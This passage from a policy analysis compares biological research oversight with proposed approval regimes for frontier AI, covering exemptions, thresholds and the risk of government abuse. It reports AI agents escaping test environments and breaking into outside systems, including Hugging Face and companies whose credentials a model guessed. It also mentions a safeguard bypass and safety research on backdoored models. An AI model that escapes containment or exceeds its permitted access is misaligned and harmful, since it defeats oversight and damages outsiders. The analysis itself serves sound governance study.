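2. If it could, a committee at the researcher's institution helps to assess the risks and benefits and to plan safeguards.
3. If a federal agency is considering funding the project, a national review body examines it and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
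4. The agency decides whether to fund it.

The policy describes the national body as "independent third-party", although federal agencies set it up and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. Each year the body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that the policy does not apply to them. If a project unexpectedly produces a dangerous result, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions can lose their federal funding for up to five years for failing to recognise and report such a result.

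Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews can begin.

### Disputed benefits and disputed harms

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the first explicit ban on research that "can significantly endanger American lives". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the policy covers broad categories of research whose loss would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. An officer of the society told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training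 instead.

In the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, warns that agencies could apply the rules' wording too permissively or too restrictively.

Evidence about the benefits and harms of gain-of-function research is inconclusive. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, four thought the research had helped to produce vaccines or treatments, and four disagreed. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an accident or outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research. One expert was convinced beyond a reasonable doubt that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, while another thought a laboratory accident was possible but found other explanations plausible too.

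Nobody can say whether gain-of-function reviews have prevented a disaster, or how much useful science they have held back. An AI regulator would probably have the same difficulty, because if it refused a training run, nobody could observe what the model would have done.

### Listed pathogens and open-ended abilities

Microbiologists have studied most select agents for decades, so officials who know a pathogen's name can look up roughly how it spreads, how dangerous it is and what kind of laboratory it needs. They can learn very little from the name of a new AI model. If a law listed dangerous abilities instead of model names, officials could not check for those abilities before training.

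Regulating by list is difficult even in biology when a new pathogen appears. At the end of 2024, the select agent list did not include the virus that causes COVID-19, except in hybrids with the earlier SARS virus. MeriTalk reports that health officials saw a trade-off in listing a newly emerged pathogen, because the extra reports and inspections would burden the places diagnosing and treating patients. New pandemic viruses are rare, but developers produce new frontier models several times a year, so a list of named models would almost always be out of date.

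The 2026 policy defines danger by its outcome, which avoids this problem but makes it less certain what the rule covers. Many legislators who want to regulate AI would have to accept the same tradeoff. The "precursor traits" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for instance, are outcomes. Biologists at least have a long record of experiments to help them estimate what a mutation might do, and they still disagree about what the 2026 policy covers.

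The rule on restricted experiments is a better precedent for AI, because it names a few specific acts for which a registered laboratory needs further permission. Requiring approval for what an AI model is allowed to do, such as starting training runs, would work in much the same way.

Somebody must decide whether a case falls under the rule. Under the 2017 framework, the funding agency decided, and only four projects reached the department's reviewers. The 2026 policy starts with the researcher's own statement and adds audits. If the review body audits a random quarter of these statements, a laboratory that wrongly declares four projects harmless has a 68% chance of having at least one audited. There are so few frontier developers that an AI regulator could examine every claim that a new model needs no approval.

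### Private money and copyable files

Withholding a government grant stops most university experiments, because the researchers cannot otherwise pay for them. Researchers also have to describe their plans when they apply, so the government learns of the work before it starts. Frontier AI developers are funded by investors and customers, so conditions on government grants would neither stop them nor reveal their plans.

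Even in biology, the rules leave a gap, and the U.S. Government acknowledges in the 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would need a new law. It strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to set up similar oversight, and warns that they may otherwise find it harder to get federal money later. Federally funded institutions have to report relevant projects they finance from other sources, but only once a year. In August, NIH (2026) proposed a broader biosafety policy, but it would also apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

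The Select Agent Program is the more useful precedent for private companies. It binds institutions whether or not they receive government grants, and 17% of those registered are commercial. A law on AI approval would also have to bind companies that never seek government funding, with penalties that affect them.

The program's physical controls are harder to apply to AI. An institution that gives up its registration has to prove that it has destroyed its samples or transferred them to another registered laboratory. Deleting a model's weights proves little, since a copy may exist elsewhere. A thief who copies the weights also leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Pathogen inventories can also miss a theft, because someone can take a tiny amount and grow more, but that thief still has to carry something out of the building.

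In other respects pathogens are harder to control than frontier models. They occur in nature, and laboratories reported finding select agents in patients, animals, food and other samples 1,484 times in 2024. A frontier model has to be built, and building one from scratch takes a very large computing cluster, which gives a regulator a chance to intervene before any weights exist.

Biology is also becoming more like AI as scientists learn to build pathogens from genetic data. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the select agent rules on genetic material cover whole genomes but not shorter sequences that could be dangerous. The 2026 policy does not restrict most computer work. Scientists may develop software that designs new biological agents and use it to produce designs, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns.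 The review applies once someone plans to make the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will have a group of agencies monitor AI in biology but has not called for a ban.

That approach makes sense for a virus, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody builds it. AI has no equivalent laboratory stage. A training run produces a finished model, which its developer can use the same day. An approval system for AI would therefore have to control computation directly, which the biology rules have so far avoided.

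### 230 institutions and a few developers

The Select Agent Program oversees 230 institutions and almost 9,000 people, while an AI regulator might oversee only about 15 companies. But AI models, unlike pathogens, can improve every few days. The program approved 960 amendments in 2024, or about four per institution. If 15 AI companies each updated one model 20 times a quarter and every update needed approval, officials would face 1,200 reviews a year. Each update would also be harder to review than many of the program's amendments, which include changes of address and the removal of completed projects.

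Even when the program's inspection reports arrive on time, they would be slow for AI. The program aims to issue them within 30 working days, or six weeks, which is as long as Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos Preview before the April announcement. The program makes an exception for urgent dangers. An AI inspector could do the same, but might have to do it much more often.

Vetting people would help less with AI than it does in biology. It makes sense to check the records of staff who can copy a model's weights, as the FBI does for people with access to anthrax. But OpenAI's AI agents, rather than its employees, broke into Hugging Face. A regulator would also have to assess the model's behaviour, and a newly trained model has no track record to check.

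### Rules that could carry over to AI

Some parts of the biological oversight systems would work in AI with fairly small changes. Registered laboratories can do most of their daily work without further approval, and only two restricted experiments needed a decision in 2024. An AI law could license a company for ordinary research and require individual approval only for a few dangerous steps. A similarly low number of decisions in AI would be encouraging only if officials could check that companies were not taking those steps without approval.

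Accident reporting is another good model. Select agent laboratories have to report every loss or release immediately, even if they recover the material. The program received hundreds of reports in 2024 and did not suspend anyone, which probably makes laboratories more willing to report honestly. A similar duty to report every escape from a test environment could have alerted a regulator weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, provided OpenAI did not expect to lose its licence for reporting.

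Researchers must halt an experiment that turns out more dangerous than expected, and the same rule suits AI training and testing. But stopping costs an AI company far more than it costs most laboratories, so the penalty for continuing would have to be larger than the money the company would save by continuing.

Inspecting containment before work begins is only partly transferable to AI. Biologists have agreed on four biosafety levels, each with requirements for buildings, equipment and training that an inspector can check. AI developers have no equally settled standard for isolating a model, so officials would have to develop one as they went along.

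The length of the funding pauses is also a warning to legislators. The pause that began in 2014 was not followed by a permanent framework until 2017. The 2025 suspension was supposed to end once a new policy was in place, but the policy came many months late, and the suspension then continued while agencies prepared to apply it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would likewise pause advanced AI development until a new department had written its rules. Without a provision for a missed deadline, such a pause could last for years even if Congress meant it to be short.

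## Exemptions for safety research and small developers

Almost every proposal for regulating AI includes exemptions. Legislators do not want to delay safety research or give a five-person company the same paperwork as Google. But an exemption lets some risky work go ahead without review, and it gives developers a reason to describe their work so that it qualifies.

### The research exclusions in the EU's AI Act

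Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Paragraph 6 excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The paragraph 6 exclusion can last for as long as anybody uses the model, whereas the paragraph 8 exclusion ends once a company puts the model into service.

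Pistillo reads paragraph 6 narrowly. The word "sole" rules out a model that also does commercial work, and the Act's preamble distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows definitions from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product research includes scaling up production. Applied to AI, these definitions would exempt a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour in a controlled setting, but not a model that helps a company use its chips more efficiently.

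Pistillo acknowledges that neither scale nor purpose always distinguishes research from product development. CERN's particle collider is enormous, but it isn't used to develop products. And a discovery that researchers make purely out of curiosity may become the basis of their company's next model.

A broad exemption for safety research could let a company automate much of its AI research without approval. For example, a company might have thousands of AI agents run experiments on making models more obedient. These agents would need much the same computing power and permissions as agents that make models more capable, and an obedient model is also a better product.

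### Do the exclusions cover the 2026 incidents?

The Hugging Face break-in began in a safety evaluation, and the incidents at Anthropic and Meta also happened during cybersecurity tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds a case from Google, which said in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during such a test, partly by guessing credentials. An exemption for safety testing would have covered the tests at all four companies.

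Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report in which Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it was a stretch to say that an agent enters service by escaping. A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

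The Commission had described developers' duties more broadly in September, when it told Soares's publication that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing.

The wording of paragraph 8 supports Scannell's view of OpenAI's prototype, because no customer had ever used it. OpenAI has a weaker case for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The exclusion in paragraph 8 does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it does not describe an accidental escape well.

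The Commission's inquiries may settle some of this. It began in August by asking more than 30 AI companies for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. By mid-October, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

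Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment despite the research exclusion. The Commission has announced no finding against either company over the summer's break-ins. But according to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an escape in May involving RubyGems, a site for sharing software.

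Under the Commission official's interpretation, a test stays exempt only while the model stays contained. This gives developers a strong reason to build good containment without slowing their research. But the rule works only in a law that penalizes developers after an escape. Under an approval law, somebody has to decide whether a test is exempt before it starts, when nobody knows whether the containment will hold.

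### What approval could cost safety research

Researchers often have to create a dangerous model to study it. Pistillo mentions experiments in which researchers built hidden triggers into models to see whether safety training would remove them, and others in which they trained models on narrowly harmful data to see how far the bad behaviour would spread. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to possess a system that can deceive humans. Without an exemption, the ban could end some of the research into why models deceive people.

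Even a short review can slow research a great deal. Suppose each experiment takes two weeks and its design depends on the result of the previous one. A team can run 26 experiments a year without review, but only eight if each one needs a 30-day review first. A product team whose work needs no approval would not face this delay.

Most such experiments use small models, so a compute threshold would exempt them without a special rule for safety research. The conflict is sharpest for tests of the newest and strongest models. A company needs those results quickly because thieves can steal a model before it is tested, but these tests are also the most likely to harm outsiders.

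A law could define the exemption in several ways.

| Basis of the exemption | Who or what is exempt | What it could let through | Would it have exempted OpenAI's July tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research meant to make AI safer | Capability research under a safety label | Yes |
| Institution | Universities, non-profits, public laboratories | A company's work, done by an exempt partner | No |
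| Containment | Tests on machines isolated to a set standard | Tests whose isolation turns out to be weak | Yes, if officials had relied on OpenAI's own description |
| Model size | Models below a compute threshold | Small models with one dangerous skill | Probably not |

Purpose is the worst basis for an exemption, because a well-intentioned test can do as much damage as a reckless one. Exempting certain institutions, such as universities, has a similar weakness, because a model is no less dangerous on their computers.

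Containment is more closely related to the danger. Officials could approve a test environment once instead of reviewing every experiment, much as a registered pathogen laboratory can do most of its work without seeking further approval. In the example, a single 30-day review would leave the team time for 23 experiments in the first year and 26 in the next. Outside experts would have to attack the environment before it was approved, and the approval should lapse when the company wants to test a much stronger model, because that model might find new ways to escape.

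Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict models' internet access until a company has dealt with its safety problems. That would allow most research to continue after an escape.

Safety researchers and small developers who are exempt from approval should still have to report incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face case shows the need for stronger duties to share information. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's scientific advisers warned in October that many incidents may go unreported. A report takes a safety team a few hours and does not delay its next experiment.

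### Three ways to measure a developer

Small companies get exemptions because a review that costs $1 million is trivial for Google but could put a start-up out of business, and because a regulator with a hundred staff cannot examine everyone who trains a model.

Computing power is the usual measure in Europe. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is harmless (WilmerHale, 2025). The Commission can also apply this label to other models because of their test results, training data or reach in the European market.

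California and New York place the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a threshold based on research spending instead, and give $1 billion a year as an example.

Consider three imaginary firms:

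- *The giant* has $40 billion in revenue, spends $15 billion a year on AI research and regularly trains models with more than 10^26 operations.
- *The start-up* has $10 million in revenue and a lot of investors' money. It trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour this costs about $278 million, and its research spending for the year comes to $400 million.
- *The modifier* has $3 million in revenue. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can copy, that another company trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It then trains the model further with 10^23 operations, at a cost of about $140,000, to make it better at breaking into computers.

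| Test | Giant | Start-up | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations by the firm itself | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| More than 10^26 operations in the model, whoever did them | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| AI research spending above $250 million | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

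The revenue test exempts a start-up even though its model may be as capable as a large company's. This is a serious flaw in a law on internal use. A company funded by investors could keep its best model in-house and use it to automate AI research for years without reaching $500 million in revenue. Revenue is a more reasonable measure for a law on release, since a company with little revenue usually has few users.

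A spending threshold of $250 million would cover the start-up, but it would soon miss developers who matched the start-up's result. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 16, as they would in three years at the older rate of progress, the same result would cost about $17 million. Those developers would then also fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations. Governments would have to lower either threshold over time to keep covering the same level of ability.

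Only one test in the table covers the modifier, and it would also cover a hospital that adapted the same model to summarise patients' notes. The Commission's guidelines avoid this because they generally treat a modifier as the new model's developer only if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The modifier in the example uses less than 0.1%.

### Regulating companies instead of models

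Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers as companies, with rules for all their frontier work. They count five to ten such firms in the United States. They argue mainly about whom a law should cover and take no position on how strict it should be, so supporters and opponents of requiring approval could both accept their proposal.

Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that compute thresholds are weak. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that got much of its ability from post-training and from the computation it used while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, and they think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

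Computation is also becoming harder to count. When a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier snapshot, they repeat some of the work, and a law has to specify whether to count it twice. It also has to specify how to count computation for models that keep learning while customers use them. If a covered model produces a better training method, the law has to specify whether it also covers a smaller model that the company trains with that method. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer such questions, but expect states to answer them differently and companies to exploit the differences.

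They also don't want a law to apply only once a model shows a dangerous ability, because that would give developers a reason not to look for one.

Their other main argument is that many risks come from the company as a whole. A developer may fail to protect a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It may also combine two models that would be fairly safe separately, such as a highly capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a lot about them. A review of either model alone could miss the danger.

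Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can judge a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks themselves because a bank that manages its risks badly can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Frontier models seem closer to the financial product, especially inside a company that updates them every few days.

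The case against compute thresholds is convincing, but spending is harder to measure than it looks. A start-up may get free computing power from an investor, or pay its researchers in shares. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law counts spending on models meant to match or surpass typical human reasoning, so a company could argue about which of its projects have that aim. It could also split its work between several firms, so the law would have to treat them as one.

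The proposal also leaves smaller firms uncovered. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this an advantage, because it spares start-ups and lets officials concentrate on the frontier, where they expect the new dangers to appear first. This is reasonable as long as frontier models cost billions. It is riskier if AI research automation makes progress much cheaper, since a company spending $400 million might then reach the frontier too. The sample law does cover a company that plans to spend $1 billion in the current year, so a well-funded newcomer could not wait until the following year to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest that a law could combine several tests. Covering any company that passes either $1 billion in research spending or 10^26 operations would include both the largest companies and a start-up that reached the frontier on $400 million.

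A company's size can determine whether it needs permission, but not when. A spending test therefore works well for licensing companies. If officials approve individual acts instead, such as training runs, the law must also specify which acts need approval.

### Universities, open-weight models and government projects

Few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so they hardly need an exemption from approval before training. A blanket exemption would mostly help companies, which could pay a university to host work that would otherwise need permission. But universities can easily afford to modify an open-weight model, and a student's modification can be as dangerous as the one in the example. Academic safety researchers need to be free to modify these models, so it makes more sense to set containment rules for a few dangerous kinds of modification than to require permission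 for every modification.

Open-weight developers already have a partial exemption in the EU. According to EuroProspects, the AI Act exempts them from some documentation duties if they use a free and open licence and publicly disclose technical components, unless their model poses systemic risk. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, reports that more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter in July warning that restrictions on open-weight models would concentrate AI in too few hands.

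That is a good argument against treating open-weight developers more harshly than others before training or internal use, but not for exempting them. Before its weights are published, an open-weight model can escape from a test or help automate research like any other model. After publication, the regulator can no longer control it, because nobody can recall the copies. The modifier would be free to train its hacking model, so before publishing the weights, the original developer should have to test what others could do with $140,000 of further training.

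Exempting government projects may leave the largest gap. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A similar exemption in an approval law would let a defence ministry train a model larger than any company's without outside review. Secrecy may justify keeping the results from the public, but it does not make the model easier to control. Officials with security clearance could review the model in private, provided they work for a different agency from the one that wants it.

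The word "exclusively" is worth adopting because, without it, a company could sell one copy of its model to the army and claim the whole project was exempt.

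## The power approval gives to the state

An official who can refuse a dangerous training run can also refuse a harmless one, or approve it in return for a favour. A developer paying $4.8 million a day for idle chips cannot wait long for an answer, so it may give officials what they want even when the law does not require it.

The US government had no law requiring approval in 2026, but it still restricted two releases and some research. These cases show how officials could abuse a formal approval power and why a government might want one.

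### Refusal as punishment

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched the models off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter arrived at 5:21pm and gave no details of the security concern.

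Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. It had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Gizmodo's *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*. The department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic sued and that a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation that the June order targeted Anthropic because of this dispute.

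The government gave a different reason. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, which draws on The Economist, adds that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem and temporarily disable the model, but the company reportedly refused.

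Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could do the same. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from its rival Google, asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that the ban took the best models away from the people who defend computer systems.

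The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. By then the government had made a similar request to OpenAI, which suggests that security was a real motive. But officials may have been quicker to act against a company they disliked. The Commerce Department published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment.

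If the law required approval, officials could punish a company by leaving its application unanswered, without having to issue an order.

### Favoured partners and hidden conditions

In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the model's abilities were similar to Mythos's, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. The restricted preview began on 26 June, and by 8 July the government had agreed to a broad launch.

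Whoever chooses the partners decides who gets a head start. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating, whereas Axios' source said the government had approved them.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but denies it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

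The think tank also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release. It notes that the Trump administration has already issued an executive order against "woke AI". If officials made such a demand before training, the developer could meet it by changing the training data. Outsiders would then have no earlier version to compare with the finished model, so they might never notice the change.

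Public rules would make such abuses riskier for officials. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August, but did not publish it. In October, Adam Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

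Even developers may not learn how officials have judged their models. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) points out that Trump's June executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share the government's assessments with developers. The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. But it could publish its deadlines and grounds for refusal without revealing how to carry out an attack.

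### Early access and control over research

Officials who review unreleased models may also want to use them. The NSA breaks codes, intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. In April it was using Mythos Preview while the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a risk, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). An agency that benefits from having a model before everyone else has a reason to delay its release longer than safety requires.

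VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime but considers the government's approach smart and proactive.

The government also intervened in research in the autumn, when the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause some of their cryptography research and to limit future work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they had told the government. *US NSA weighing restrictions on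 AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that Google also paused its research. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November.

Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering further rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and would give the NSA a first look at any significant findings. The agency also wants to limit customers' ability to find such weaknesses with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

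Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in their joint statement of 5 December that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, but did not mention a pause.

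The government has a strong case for some control here. A published method for breaking widely used encryption could expose private data before anyone had time to replace the encryption, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research and who sees the results.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. Soghoian also distrusts the NSA's double role in spying and defence. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian as saying that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". An agency that hears of a weakness first could use it for spying before warning anyone. The NSA did warn the public on 2 December, which VandeHei reports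 was sooner than the companies had expected. But the companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long the agency waited.

A clearance requirement would also affect who can do research. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

### Why outsiders notice less before release

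When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers noticed immediately. The executives wrote their letter within two days, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. The cryptography pause took nothing away from customers, and it had lasted for weeks before journalists heard about it.

| Government action in 2026 | Form | When outsiders learned of it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Unpublished order | The same day | Withdrawn after 18 days |
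| Restricted preview of GPT-5.6 | Request | The day before the preview | Government agreed to broad launch by 8 July |
| Framework for frontier models | Unpublished document | August, but not its contents | Still unpublished in October |
| Pause in cryptography research | Request | Weeks later, through anonymous sources | Still in place in early December |

A refused training run might attract even less attention, because no product would disappear. The company would soon need approval for its next run, so it might prefer not to complain. Employees could still tell journalists, as people familiar with the cryptography pause did, but they would risk prosecution if the application contained classified information.

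### Legal limits in the United States

A developer could challenge an abusive decision in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines which restrictions on AI would survive a legal challenge. Mark and Scher favour requiring approval for dangerous models, and want legislators to write laws that courts will uphold.

The First Amendment to the US constitution protects free speech, which can include computer code. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export encryption software, arguing that it prevented him from teaching his own encryption program or discussing it at conferences. The courts sided with Bernstein because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. But the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the law is still unsettled.

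Mark and Scher conclude that the constitution probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which nobody reads to learn an idea. It probably also protects what people write with a model's help. A secret government demand to change a model's political answers might therefore be easier to challenge than a refusal to let a company train the model, but only if someone found out about it.

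A government ban on publishing research faces the strictest legal test. Courts presume such a ban is unconstitutional unless publication would pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think a law classifying AI research as secret would have to pass this test. A compulsory version of the cryptography pause might have to as well, at least where it stopped researchers from publishing. A ban on publishing a method for breaking the encryption banks use might pass, but a ban on publishing most AI research would not.

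Requiring approval before release would be easier to defend, because courts allow some licensing systems that affect speech if the procedure protects applicants. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt court review. Training a model or using it internally involves no publication, so free-speech claims would probably be weaker still. Developers may therefore have the least constitutional protection during training and internal use, which outsiders see less of than releases.

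Administrative law imposes a different limit. Under the "major questions doctrine", an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Like LawAI, Mark and Scher conclude that an approval requirement would need a new law. They also warn that normal rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI.

The June order shows how far officials may stretch an existing law. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The department treated remote access to a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests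 that the department did not already have that power. But Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days, and such a short order can do most of its damage before a court rules on it.

The constitution also guarantees due process, which means the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away something a person is entitled to. Mark and Scher do not expect this to be a serious obstacle to an approval law, but they advise legislators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A developer that meets the published criteria has a strong claim if the law says officials *must* approve its application, but a much weaker one if the law says they *may*.

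All these protections depend on somebody going to court. When a company agrees to a government request, as the AI companies reportedly did over cryptography, a judge may never review it.

### Would a statute shrink informal power?

Supporters of approval can reply that the government restricted AI companies in 2026 without an approval law, so rejecting such a law would not stop officials from intervening. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and court review might give them less room to abuse their power. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision.

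If such a law had been in force in June and had required written reasons and a court hearing within 14 days, Lutnick would have had to explain what was wrong with Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could have shown the judge that other models found the same flaws. The government might still have won, but it would have had to explain why it had acted only against Anthropic.

But a statute does not reduce officials' informal power if they can bypass it. Trump's executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress therefore wants the safeguards to apply regardless of which legal authority officials use. Without such a clause, an approval requirement would add to the ways officials can already pressure companies.

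The law would also have to deal with officials who do not answer an application. It could treat the application as approved if they missed the deadline, which would stop them from punishing a company by delay. But an overworked regulator might then let a dangerous run go ahead by accident. The law could require officials who needed more time to ask a judge for it.

The regulator could also publish how many applications each company made, what officials decided and how long each decision took, without revealing technical details. Suppose five companies each make eight applications a year and officials refuse three of the 40. If the refusals were random, the chance that all three would fall on one particular company would be about 0.6%. Unlike a single refusal, such a result would give Congress a reason to investigate, though it would not prove bias, because the company might be less careful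 than the others.

The argument for replacing informal power with a statute is convincing for releases, because the government already controls them in practice. It is weaker for training and internal use, where the main known interventions are the cryptography pause and the brief restriction on Anthropic's foreign staff. An approval law would give officials much more power at those stages than they have used so far, which is another reason to require approval for only a few clearly defined acts.

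### Power in the hands of companies

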